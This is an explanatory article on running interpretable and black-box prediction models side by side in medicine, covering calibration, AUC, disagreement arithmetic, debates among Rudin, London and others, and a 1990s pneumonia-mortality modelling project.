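# Interpretable models paired with more accurate black-box models in medicine and spaceflight

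## What it means to run two models on one decision

Prediction models in medicine and engineering turn measurements of a person or a machine into an estimate, such as the chance that someone will have a heart attack within ten years. Some are short enough for a doctor or an engineer to read in full. Others, such as neural networks, involve more arithmetic than anyone can follow but make fewer mistakes on some tasks. When lives depend on the answer, people sometimes run one of each on the same decision, hoping to get accuracy from the complex model and a calculation they can check from the simple one.

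A hypothetical patient at a general practice in England has no history of heart disease. QRISK3, a statistical formula that researchers developed from British health records, puts the patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke at 10%, while a neural network puts it at 5%. If the treatment threshold is 7.5%, a doctor who follows QRISK3 would offer treatment and a doctor who follows the network would not. Gaps of this size are ordinary. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 prediction techniques to the records of 3.6 million patients. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5% to 10.5% had a risk of 2.4% to 7.2% according to a neural network.

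The network was not the better model here. Some patients drop out of the records because they move away or die of other causes. The machine learning models in this comparison treated all of them as if they had stayed free of heart disease, and so underestimated risk. A doctor who saw only the two percentages could not have known this, and the usual summary of performance would not have helped, because the models scored almost the same on it. Li and colleagues concluded that doctors should prefer models like QRISK3.

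### Interpretable models, black-box models and explanations

An interpretable model is one whose full path from inputs to output a person can read and check. It may be a points score (two points for age over 75, one for low blood pressure), a short list of if-then rules, or an additive model, which bases its prediction on the sum of separate contributions from each input. Rudin, Chen and colleagues use the word more loosely in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), for any model that obeys constraints that make it easier for people in its field to understand. They distinguish fully interpretable models from partly interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tables of meaningful measurements. A program that trains such a model typically minimises the average error on past cases plus a constant C times a penalty for complexity, such as the number of rules. A larger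 C gives a shorter model, which may make more errors.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black-box model as one whose calculation is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Even a three-line formula would count if it were secret. Spaceflight also uses physics-based models, which are simulations built from known physical equations. These fit neither description neatly, because engineers can inspect their parts even when the whole is too large to follow by hand.

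A model pair is an interpretable model and a black-box model applied to the same decision. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the two give different answers. The usual reason for keeping the black-box model is its greater accuracy, though Rudin disputes that black-box models are generally more accurate.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a second method produces afterwards. It often takes the form of a small, readable model, so it is easily confused with the interpretable model in a pair, but the two differ in what they are trained to predict. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) built both kinds of model from the same records. Its "mimic model" was trained to reproduce the black box's scores by minimising the average squared difference between its output and those scores. Its "outcome model" was trained on what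 actually happened to people, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

Suppose a black-box model predicts a low risk for a patient who later dies. A perfect copy of that model predicts the same low risk, while a model trained on patient outcomes might predict a high one. So an explanation that mimics the black box does not provide an independent assessment of the patient, even if it is mathematically a separate model. If its prediction differs from the black box's, the difference shows only that the copy is imperfect.

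Rudin argues that an interpretable model built to explain a black box must be imperfect, since one that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanatory model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when their predictions match, the two models may reach them for different reasons. In American criminal records, age and number of past offences correlate with race, so an explanatory model could use race to reproduce the predictions of a black box that never used it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) repeats the warning for clinical work and often favours interpretable models there, but notes that the classical ones can oversimplify data with complex interactions.

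### Four ways to use a pair

An investigator can use the interpretable model to look for faults in the black box before anybody relies on it. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model and the outcome model the same additive form, so that each input had a curve in both, and then subtracted one curve from the other. They tested this approach on a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The released data held 16 inputs. The police said the score used eight of them, and the mimic model gave weight only to those eight. The researchers then tested COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The curves for age differed at 18 and 19, where the mimic model predicted low risk but the real outcomes suggested that risk was highest among the young.

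A gap like that is a reason to investigate further. Only 3% of the COMPAS records concerned people aged 18 to 20, and Tan and colleagues list several possible causes of the difference, including inputs that the company had and the investigators lacked. No individual receives two answers in an audit. Afterwards, the black box goes into service, goes back for repair, or is dropped.

With **routing**, a program sends each case to one of the two models. For example, it might use a short rule list for the patients whom the rules cover and the black box for everyone else. The share of cases that the interpretable model answers is the transparency share, which papers on these hybrid models call "transparency". Each patient gets a single answer, and a doctor can check the reasons for it if it came from the interpretable model.

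One way to use two models is to show both outputs to a person, who then decides. This makes sense if the person has information that neither model uses, such as how ill the patient looks. Rudin points out that combining outside knowledge with a black-box score is hard because nobody can see which facts the score already includes. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable model shown beside the black box reveals which facts it uses itself, but not which facts the black box uses.

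**Takeover at a limit.** Vehicles and other continuously controlled machines can carry a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe within stated limits. A more capable controller, perhaps a neural network, steers most of the time. A monitor switches control to the backup when the vehicle comes too close to one of the limits. The two controllers' steering commands may differ constantly without causing a switch, because the monitor responds only to the limits. The backup has to keep the vehicle safe, but it doesn't have to steer well.

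### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

All four uses require a way to compare the models. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the standard measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

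Turning a predicted risk into a yes/no answer requires a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had benign tumours and 20 had cancer. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who were classed as high risk, was 95% (414 of 434). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who fell below the threshold, was 64% (296 of 460). A higher threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Accuracy, the share of all women classified correctly, was 79% (710 of 894).

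The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Medical papers often call the AUC the C statistic.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. ADNEX's risks were too low overall, and the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. AUC can't reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the risks. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then have a predicted risk above 1%, and doctors would advise even the most obvious cancer patient against advanced surgery.

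### Why models with nearly equal AUC differ on individuals

Poor calibration is one reason two models can give different answers for the same patient. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart risk, QRISK2 (an earlier version of QRISK3) and NICE Framingham, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the same 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, so at least 96 would get different answers. NICE Framingham overstated risk, despite its marginally higher AUC. Such problems can easily go unnoticed, because studies of machine learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other measure of performance, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery.

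Fixing the calibration would not make two models agree, because they can rank patients differently and still have the same AUC. Suppose Ann and Bob have a disease and Cat and Dan don't. One model ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, Ann, Cat, Bob, Dan. Another ranks them Bob, Dan, Ann, Cat. There are four ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and each model ranks the sick patient higher in three of them, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If the hospital can treat only the patient with the highest predicted risk, it would treat Ann using the first model and Bob using the second.

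Two models can also disagree about real patients. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) compared QRISK3 with a second model that also accounted for differences between general practices. The two were equivalent in discrimination (the ability to rank patients that AUC measures) and calibration, yet patients at about 10% on QRISK3 ranged from 7.6% to 13.3% on the second model. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the second model put 19.7% of the patients with QRISK3 scores between 8.5% and 9.5% above the threshold, and 24.4% of those between 10.5% and 11.5% below it. This is better evidence than the invented patient's two percentages because neither model was systematically too low. The spread is also narrower than the gap between those percentages.

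AUC has a further weakness when most people are at low risk. Li and colleagues observe that correctly ranking two patients with risks of 1% and 1.5% may count as much as correctly ranking two with risks of 10% and 20%, even though doctors care much more about the second pair. A sample with many easy cases can also inflate AUC. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility treatment example in which the reported AUC was high partly because so many cases were obvious.

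*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems where competing models perform about equally well but make conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea from yes/no answers to risk estimates. Even models of the same kind can conflict. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained image-reading networks in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The batch with the least disagreement, which classified blood cells, was not unanimous on 1.2% of the images. The batch with the most, which read breast ultrasounds, was not unanimous on 50%. An interpretable model and a black box can therefore be expected to disagree on some cases even if neither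 captures anything the other misses.

### What accuracy implies about the disagreements

On a yes/no question, the overall accuracies and the disagreement rate together fix how often each model is right when the two differ. Write B for the accuracy of the black-box model, I for the accuracy of the interpretable model and d for the disagreement rate. Two opposite answers to a yes/no question cannot both be right or both be wrong, so in every disagreement exactly one model is right. Let x be the share of all cases in which only the black-box model is right, and y the share in which only the interpretable model is. Then

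x + y = d

The cases in which both are right add the same amount to B and to I, so they vanish from the difference:

x − y = B − I

Adding the two equations gives x = (d + B − I)/2. Dividing by d gives the share of disagreements in which the black-box model is right:

x/d = 1/2 + (B − I)/(2d)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, a black-box model with an accuracy of 0.90 and an interpretable model with an accuracy of 0.85. The models disagree on 12% of patients, or 120. By the formula, the black-box model is right in 1/2 + 0.05/0.24, or about 71%, of these disagreements. The black-box model is therefore right for 85 of these patients and the interpretable model for the other 35. Among the patients on whom the models agree, both are right for 815 and wrong for 65.

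| Of 1,000 patients | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model right | 815 | 85 | 900 |
| Black-box model wrong | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The less accurate model is right in 35 of the 120 disagreements, or 29%, which is too often to ignore. But a doctor who always sides with the black box gets 900 patients right, and one who judges each disagreement separately must pick the right side more than 71% of the time to do better. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would average 875. To beat the black box, the doctor needs some sign of which disagreements are the 35. The formula can't provide that, because it gives only an average over all the disagreements. The interpretable model might be right in most disagreements about, say, very old patients, but finding such a group takes data on the cases themselves.

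For a given gap in accuracy, the more often the two models disagree, the closer the black-box model comes to being right in only half of the disagreements. With the same two accuracies, the disagreement rate could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. The black-box model would be right in every disagreement at a rate of 0.05, but in only 60% of them at 0.25.

The counts 85 and 35 are enough to test whether the gap is real. McNemar's test divides the square of their difference by their sum, giving 2,500/120, or about 20.8. If the models were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would turn up by chance about one time in twenty, so 20.8 is strong evidence that the black box is more accurate. With 100 patients and the same proportions, the value would be about 2.1, and the hospital could not tell which model was better. Comparing models case by case can reveal differences that overall accuracy obscures.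 Among 50 of the networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained on abdominal CT scans, a deliberately cautious comparison of overall accuracies separated only two from the best, while McNemar's test on the test images separated 43 of the other 49.

The arithmetic counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so a rule that weighs errors by the harm they do may favour a different model. It applies to risk estimates only once a threshold has turned them into yes or no, and the choice of threshold can change whether the models agree. For the patient with risks of 10% and 5%, they disagree if the threshold is 7.5% but agree if it is 20%. The arithmetic also requires that there be only two possible answers, because with three or more, two models can differ and both be wrong.

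Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. The models agree on 880 of the 1,000 patients, and both are wrong about 65 of those, or about 7%. An agreed answer is still somewhat safer than the black box's answers overall, of which 10% are wrong. But those 65 patients account for almost two thirds of the black box's 100 errors, and comparing the two outputs cannot identify them.

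Lockfisch and colleagues found the same thing in medical images. They recommend automating the cases on which several models agree and sending the rest to experts, and in their tests this generally raised accuracy on the automated cases. On chest X-rays, however, whole groups of networks repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which they attributed to shared biases. An interpretable model built in a different way may share fewer errors with a black box than a second neural network would, but the two can easily make the same mistakes if both learned from the same mislabelled records or lack the same crucial test result. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, a specialist who settled all 120 disagreements correctly would raise the number of right answers from 900 to 935, but would not be asked about the 65 cases that both models got wrong.

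## The argument over accuracy and understanding

At the imaginary hospital, the black box is right for 50 more patients in every 1,000 than the interpretable model. Some people think a comparison like that is enough reason to base decisions on the more accurate model, even if no one can understand how it works. They often argue for this with a story about surgery.

### Two versions of the surgeon

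In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, asked readers on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One is a black-box AI that cannot explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate, and the other is a human with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Cynthia Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin had already described a similar choice in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). An audience of AI researchers chose between a human surgeon who could explain anything about the operation but had a 15% chance of causing the patient's death, and a robot that had a 2% chance of failure but would not answer questions. All but one voted for the robot.

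Out of every 100 patients, Hinton's AI cures 10 more than the human does, and the robot in the other version saves 13 more. The vote is hard to fault if these numbers are right, but both stories stipulate that they are, and that they apply to the patient who is choosing. A real patient would know only a rate measured on other people, perhaps at another hospital. Both stories also assume that the better surgeon has to be opaque. Rudin and Radin told their version to object to it. They asked why the robot had to be a black box, which patients the 2% and the 15% came from, and how someone with a clotting disorder was supposed to tell the robot about it.

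Hinton asks whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Someone can answer "no" and still choose the human surgeon, so that answer doesn't imply that explanations are worthless.

Neither story contains an interpretable model. The human surgeon can answer questions, but nobody can trace every step from what the surgeon sees to what the surgeon does. Also, only one surgeon can operate, while a hospital can run two prediction models on the same patient and compare their predictions.

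### Whether anyone has to choose

Rudin thinks people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding, because with enough effort they can usually find an interpretable model that is just as accurate. She makes this claim mainly about tables of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure or number of past offences. Part of her evidence is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

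She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. The most accurate models at the end of this process were short. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and one won a prize.

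Her general argument for expecting this concerns the "Rashomon set". The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Take the most accurate model that a standard powerful method produces from a dataset, and let e be its error rate. Choose a small margin m. The Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ e + m

A finite dataset can't identify one model as the true one, and many models that make different predictions may have error rates close to the lowest. These models form the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a much simpler function could approximate closely. That function would have nearly the same error rate, so it would probably be in the set too, which means that an accurate interpretable model probably exists. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common,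 since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

This makes the existence of such a model plausible but doesn't prove that one exists for any particular dataset. A set of accurate models can be enormous and contain no readable ones. For example, millions of slightly different neural networks might classify X-rays equally well, while no short list of rules about pixels comes close to their accuracy. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, and reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. These models are only partly interpretable, because a person can see which parts the network matched but can't follow how it measured their similarity.

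Finding the model can also be difficult. Rudin notes that a laptop might take until the end of the universe to check every possible rule list for even a fairly small dataset. CORELS, the program that produced the three rules for Florida, uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them, and it finished in under a minute.

Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Even where she is right, the existence of so many models also makes it likely that the interpretable one and the black box will give different predictions for some individual cases.

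Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither would outlaw Hinton's black-box surgeon unless an interpretable one matched its 90% cure rate, so she and Hinton disagree less about the law than about how often a case like his arises. In 2018, Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. That is one researcher's experience, and the accuracy gap has to be measured for each task.

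### Aspirin, lithium and validated accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of understanding that critics of black boxes demand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. As *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) puts the argument, if doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain how it works or why it harms some patients, they may also use a generally reliable AI that they don't understand.

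London starts from the premise that medical knowledge is incomplete. Trials can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why, and tests can likewise show that a model is accurate before anyone knows how it works. A less accurate model misses more diseases and sends more healthy people for needless tests. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that harm.

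He adds that trusting explanations has hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Interpretable models carry a similar risk, since a doctor may trust a rule just for sounding medically sensible.

London wants strict evidence for black-box models. Developers would have to state the model's exact task, test it on several datasets that reflect different settings rather than only on old records from one hospital, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep checking it as practice changes.

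Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that the comparison with lithium confuses two kinds of ignorance. A doctor may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but does know that this patient is getting it because they have unstable moods and the drug helped similar people in trials. A doctor who passes on a black box's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it. Chan's distinction seems right, but it doesn't always justify choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate black box. A doctor with a well-tested black box at least knows how often it was right about similar patients, which is also much of what doctors learn about lithium from trials.

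Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, turns London's phrase against him, suggesting that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate interpretable systems may itself be a lethal prejudice, because it may reduce the benefits of AI to patients or even harm them. This could happen if doctors misread the black box's predictions or ignored correct ones. The argument works only if doctors use interpretable models better than black boxes, which needs to be tested in experiments.

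### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor has good grounds to believe a program's output if the program is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, the doctor has a reason to trust the dose it gives for the next patient, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

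Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. First, developers can verify a program by comparing its answers with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with experimental data. Second, they can analyse its robustness, to see whether a result comes from the thing they are modelling or from a quirk of the model. Third, users can look at the program's record of success and failure. Fourth, experts can judge the program. Durán and Jongsma would add transparency as a further sign, though they deny that it is enough by itself.

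Durán and Jongsma argue that relying on transparency leads to a regress. Suppose a second program, P, displays the inner workings of a black box, A. The doctor now has an appealing picture of A, perhaps a decision tree or a heatmap, but needs a reason to believe it is accurate. If P is opaque too, the doctor also needs a reason to trust P. This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations. It has much less force against an interpretable model that makes its own predictions, because a doctor can read a five-line points score without a second program. Durán and Jongsma also suspect that insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of medical AI, but that depends on how much accuracy is lost, which is the question Rudin raises.

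If a process is right 90% of the time, a doctor has as much reason to trust it in the 10% of cases in which it is wrong as in the rest. A process that is reliable at one hospital also may not be as reliable at another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

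They don't claim that a trustworthy prediction tells a doctor what to do. Imagine an algorithm that correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between having grounds for a belief and having grounds to act on it.

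### Doubts about post hoc explanations

Two groups argued in 2021 against hospitals keeping an accurate black box and attaching an explanation to each output. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam considered heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A highlighted area of a chest X-ray may contain both useful and useless information, and the heatmap doesn't show which the model used. Doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for. Rudin gives an extreme example in which the heatmap for classifying a photograph as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one for classifying it as a flute.

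Boris Babic and colleagues made a broader objection in *Science*. According to the trade publication HealthExec, they point out that the black box remains the basis for the decision even when an explanation accompanies it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that Babic's group called such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output without giving real understanding of it. Babic's group shares Rudin's distrust of explanations, but its preference for thorough testing over an explanation for every prediction is closer to London's position.

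Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations don't reproduce a black box's reasoning but argue that such explanations can still be useful. They cite a study in which radiologists who worked with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. They add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

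The defence may be right about some tools, but an explanation of a black box's prediction is not a second opinion on it. The interpretable model in a pair makes its own prediction, so it avoids the "fool's gold" objection. The objection applies again if a doctor follows the black box and then gives the patient the interpretable model's reasons as if they were the black box's.

### The patient's claim to reasons

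Chan argues that effective and respectful care requires a doctor who can explain a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Patients who understand a frightening diagnosis may be less likely to deny it, and patients who understand the reason for side effects may be more willing to continue treatment. He cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to stick to their treatment. If a cure required months of difficult treatment after the operation, a human surgeon who could explain that treatment might close some of the 10-point gap in Hinton's story.

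Chan would allow black boxes in two situations. One is when the patient is so gravely ill that little is lost by giving up explanation. The other is "co-pilot" use, in which the doctor independently confirms the AI's suggestion. Chan recognises that this rules out many of the cases in which a black box would be most valuable, because the attraction of such systems is that they may find what a doctor could not.

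The patient's claim to the best outcome favors accuracy over understanding. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. For a patient with cancer, 10 extra cures in every 100 is a lot to give up for an explanation. Some patients would still choose the explanation, and others would be content not to know how the machine worked. That is a reason to tell patients about the trade-off and let them choose, rather than ban black-box models for everyone.

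How much reasons matter also depends on the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses whether to withhold or stop treatment that offers no real benefit. Families and doctors often dispute these decisions because the medical expectations are unclear, or because the family can't tell whether the real motive is to ration care. A black box that gives a poor prognosis without explaining it may make such a dispute worse, although the paper allows that greater accuracy might compensate. A patient has much less reason to ask for an explanation when a model picks out X-rays for a radiologist to read first.

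Durán and Jongsma point out that patients usually need to discuss the available treatments, the risks and their own priorities, and that a doctor can do this without explaining the algorithm. A system that offers only one treatment restricts the patient's autonomy, whether it is a black box or a readable points score. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, takes a similar middle position. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

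### The argument for running both

If London is right and the black box is more accurate in good tests, a hospital can keep that accuracy by following the black box by default. The hospital can also run an interpretable model alongside it to catch errors that the tests could not reveal.

Tests miss an error when the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. Rudin describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed with portable machines, the word helps the network predict pneumonia in any test on images from the same hospital. The network would score well and then fail at a hospital that labelled its images differently. A points score based on breathing rate, oxygen level and age would not use the label, and a doctor could confirm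 that by reading the scoring rules.

Tests also don't detect errors in a particular patient's data. If a clerk has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake in each entry, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. When a model with many inputs disagrees with one that has few, a mistyped number is one of the first things to look for.

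Something similar happened outside medicine during the 2018 California wildfires, when Google displayed air-quality ratings from a secret machine learning model made by the company BreezoMeter. The ratings described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people's cars were covered in ash. Several other models rated the air as dangerous. Rudin uses the episode to argue for replacing such models, but it also shows that comparing models can expose a failure in time to act.

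Comparing the two models' predictions can reveal a drop in accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes. Every disagreement on a yes/no question is an error by one of the models, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. In the imaginary hospital, the error rates add up to 25%. If the disagreement rate among a large number of new patients rises from 12% to 30%, the error rates must now add up to at least 30%, so at least one model has become less accurate. A hospital that predicts ten-year risk would otherwise wait years to find out. The comparison doesn't show which model has deteriorated, and it misses any new error that both models make.

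A second black box could raise the same alarm, but an interpretable model makes it easier to work out what the alarm means. If its prediction depends on two points added for low blood pressure, a nurse can take the blood pressure again.

### When the check is the weaker model

One objection is that the interpretable model may be wrong more often than the black box it is supposed to check. In the imaginary hospital, the black box is right in 71% of the disagreements, so doctors who overrule it at random will usually be wrong. Overruling it helps only if the doctors are right more than half the time when they do.

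But an interpretable model can be a useful check without being more accurate than the black box. At the imaginary hospital, the black box is about four times as likely to be wrong when the two models disagree as when they agree. Reviewing a disagreement helps if the specialist can learn something new by repeating a measurement, ordering another test or examining the patient. If there is no time or no further information, the objection holds and the doctor should follow the more accurate model.

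The review also has drawbacks. Rudin complains that a black box with an explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot, and a pair has the same problem. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that clinicians may place unwarranted confidence in models that emphasise explainability, and that they seem less able to spot and correct these models' major errors. If so, some doctors will trust the points score over the black box because they can read it.

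### Picking the answer one prefers

Having two outputs makes it easier for people to choose the one they already wanted. A doctor who likes to treat early can follow whichever model gives the higher risk, which means treating everyone whom either model flags. This catches more true cases but also treats more people who didn't need it. A hospital that wants to save money can treat only the patients whom both models flag. Either policy might be reasonable if the hospital adopted it openly and measured the results. The danger is that people slip into one without admitting it, or switch between them from patient to patient.

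Doctors already use discretion when they have only one model, as the case of the baby at risk of sepsis shows. Hatherley and colleagues even suggest giving users several recommendations or explanations instead of one, so that they have to think before accepting an answer. Studies should test whether doctors do think harder or just choose the convenient answer. A hospital can limit this problem by deciding in advance which model to follow by default and what justifies departing from it, and by recording every departure.

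Blame is harder to manage. Chan worries that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice and turns out to be wrong may be accused of irresponsibility. When two models disagree, the patient's file will contain a prediction that contradicts the doctor's decision, whichever model the doctor follows. Doctors might then choose the answer that is easier to defend, which will often be the interpretable model's, even when the black box is more likely to be right. When an AI and a doctor disagree, Chan suggests consulting a colleague or telling the patient about the conflict and letting the patient decide. Both would also work when two models disagree, but a patient who hears two conflicting percentages needs to know how accurate each model is and why they might differ.

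### Whether the interpretable model could work alone

An interpretable model can be good enough to check a black box without being good enough to replace it, because checking is easier. Chan compares an AI co-pilot to a spelling checker, and the comparison fits the interpretable model in a pair even better. A spelling checker catches mistakes in text it could not have written, and the writer can dismiss its false alarms. Similarly, a short model may be too crude to be relied on alone in a hospital ward but still show that a patient's oxygen reading is inconsistent with a low-risk prediction.

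The objection does hold when the accuracy gap is zero or too small to matter. The hospital could then drop the black box without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It would have only one model to maintain, and it could give every patient reasons for the model's prediction. Comparing two equally accurate models might still reveal some of the errors each one makes, but the hospital would have to show that this was worth the extra work.

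Pairing the models therefore makes most sense when the black box is clearly more accurate, the interpretable model makes different mistakes, and someone has the time and information to investigate disagreements. Pairing only partly satisfies the patient's claim to reasons. The doctor can explain how the interpretable model reached an answer that both models share, but if the models disagree and the doctor follows the black box, the only detailed reasons available support the answer the doctor rejected.

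Rudin's weaker proposal would make pairs easier to try, because a developer who has to report the accuracy of interpretable methods must first build an interpretable model. A hospital could then run that model silently beside the black box for a few months and count how many disagreements between the two lead to a correction.

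## Pneumonia deaths and the rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They wanted to help doctors decide which patients they could safely treat at home. One of the readable models produced a rule that would have endangered people with asthma. The researchers then decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, although nobody had seen the same rule in it.

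### The records and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. Each record held 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure, test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

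One model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The neural network had about 600 weights and took 24 hours to train. Cooper and colleagues noted that adding medical knowledge to a trained network was difficult.

A third model, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), consisted of if-then rules. One program generated many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then high risk", and another chose a subset. If the rules that applied to a patient conflicted, the model added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total.

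The doctors on the project wanted a low-risk group in which no more than about 1% of patients died. When the program weighted missed deaths and false alarms equally, its rules were 90% accurate, but of the 451 test patients who died, they put 422 in the low-risk group. When it weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, the rules put only 15 of them there. The low-risk group then held 35% of all patients and met the doctors' target, but accuracy fell to 45% because the rules classed so many survivors as high-risk.

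Ambrosino and colleagues hoped for a model that a doctor could work out on paper. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, which was far too many for that. A doctor could read any single rule but could hardly follow how all of them voted.

### How much accuracy was at stake

Cooper and colleagues compared the models by the death rate among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the patients in the safest 30% died. When the group ranged from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' death rates were all within one percentage point of each other. A difference of one percentage point matters when death rates are this low, but the test set was too small to show which differences were real. The researchers estimated that distinguishing another model from the logistic regression would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million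 for some comparisons.

The 1995 and 1997 papers give no AUCs. The figures that people usually quote for this project, 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, match the 0.863 and 0.774 in a later paper on different patients, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That paper covers 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. Its models predicted death, severe complications or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies.

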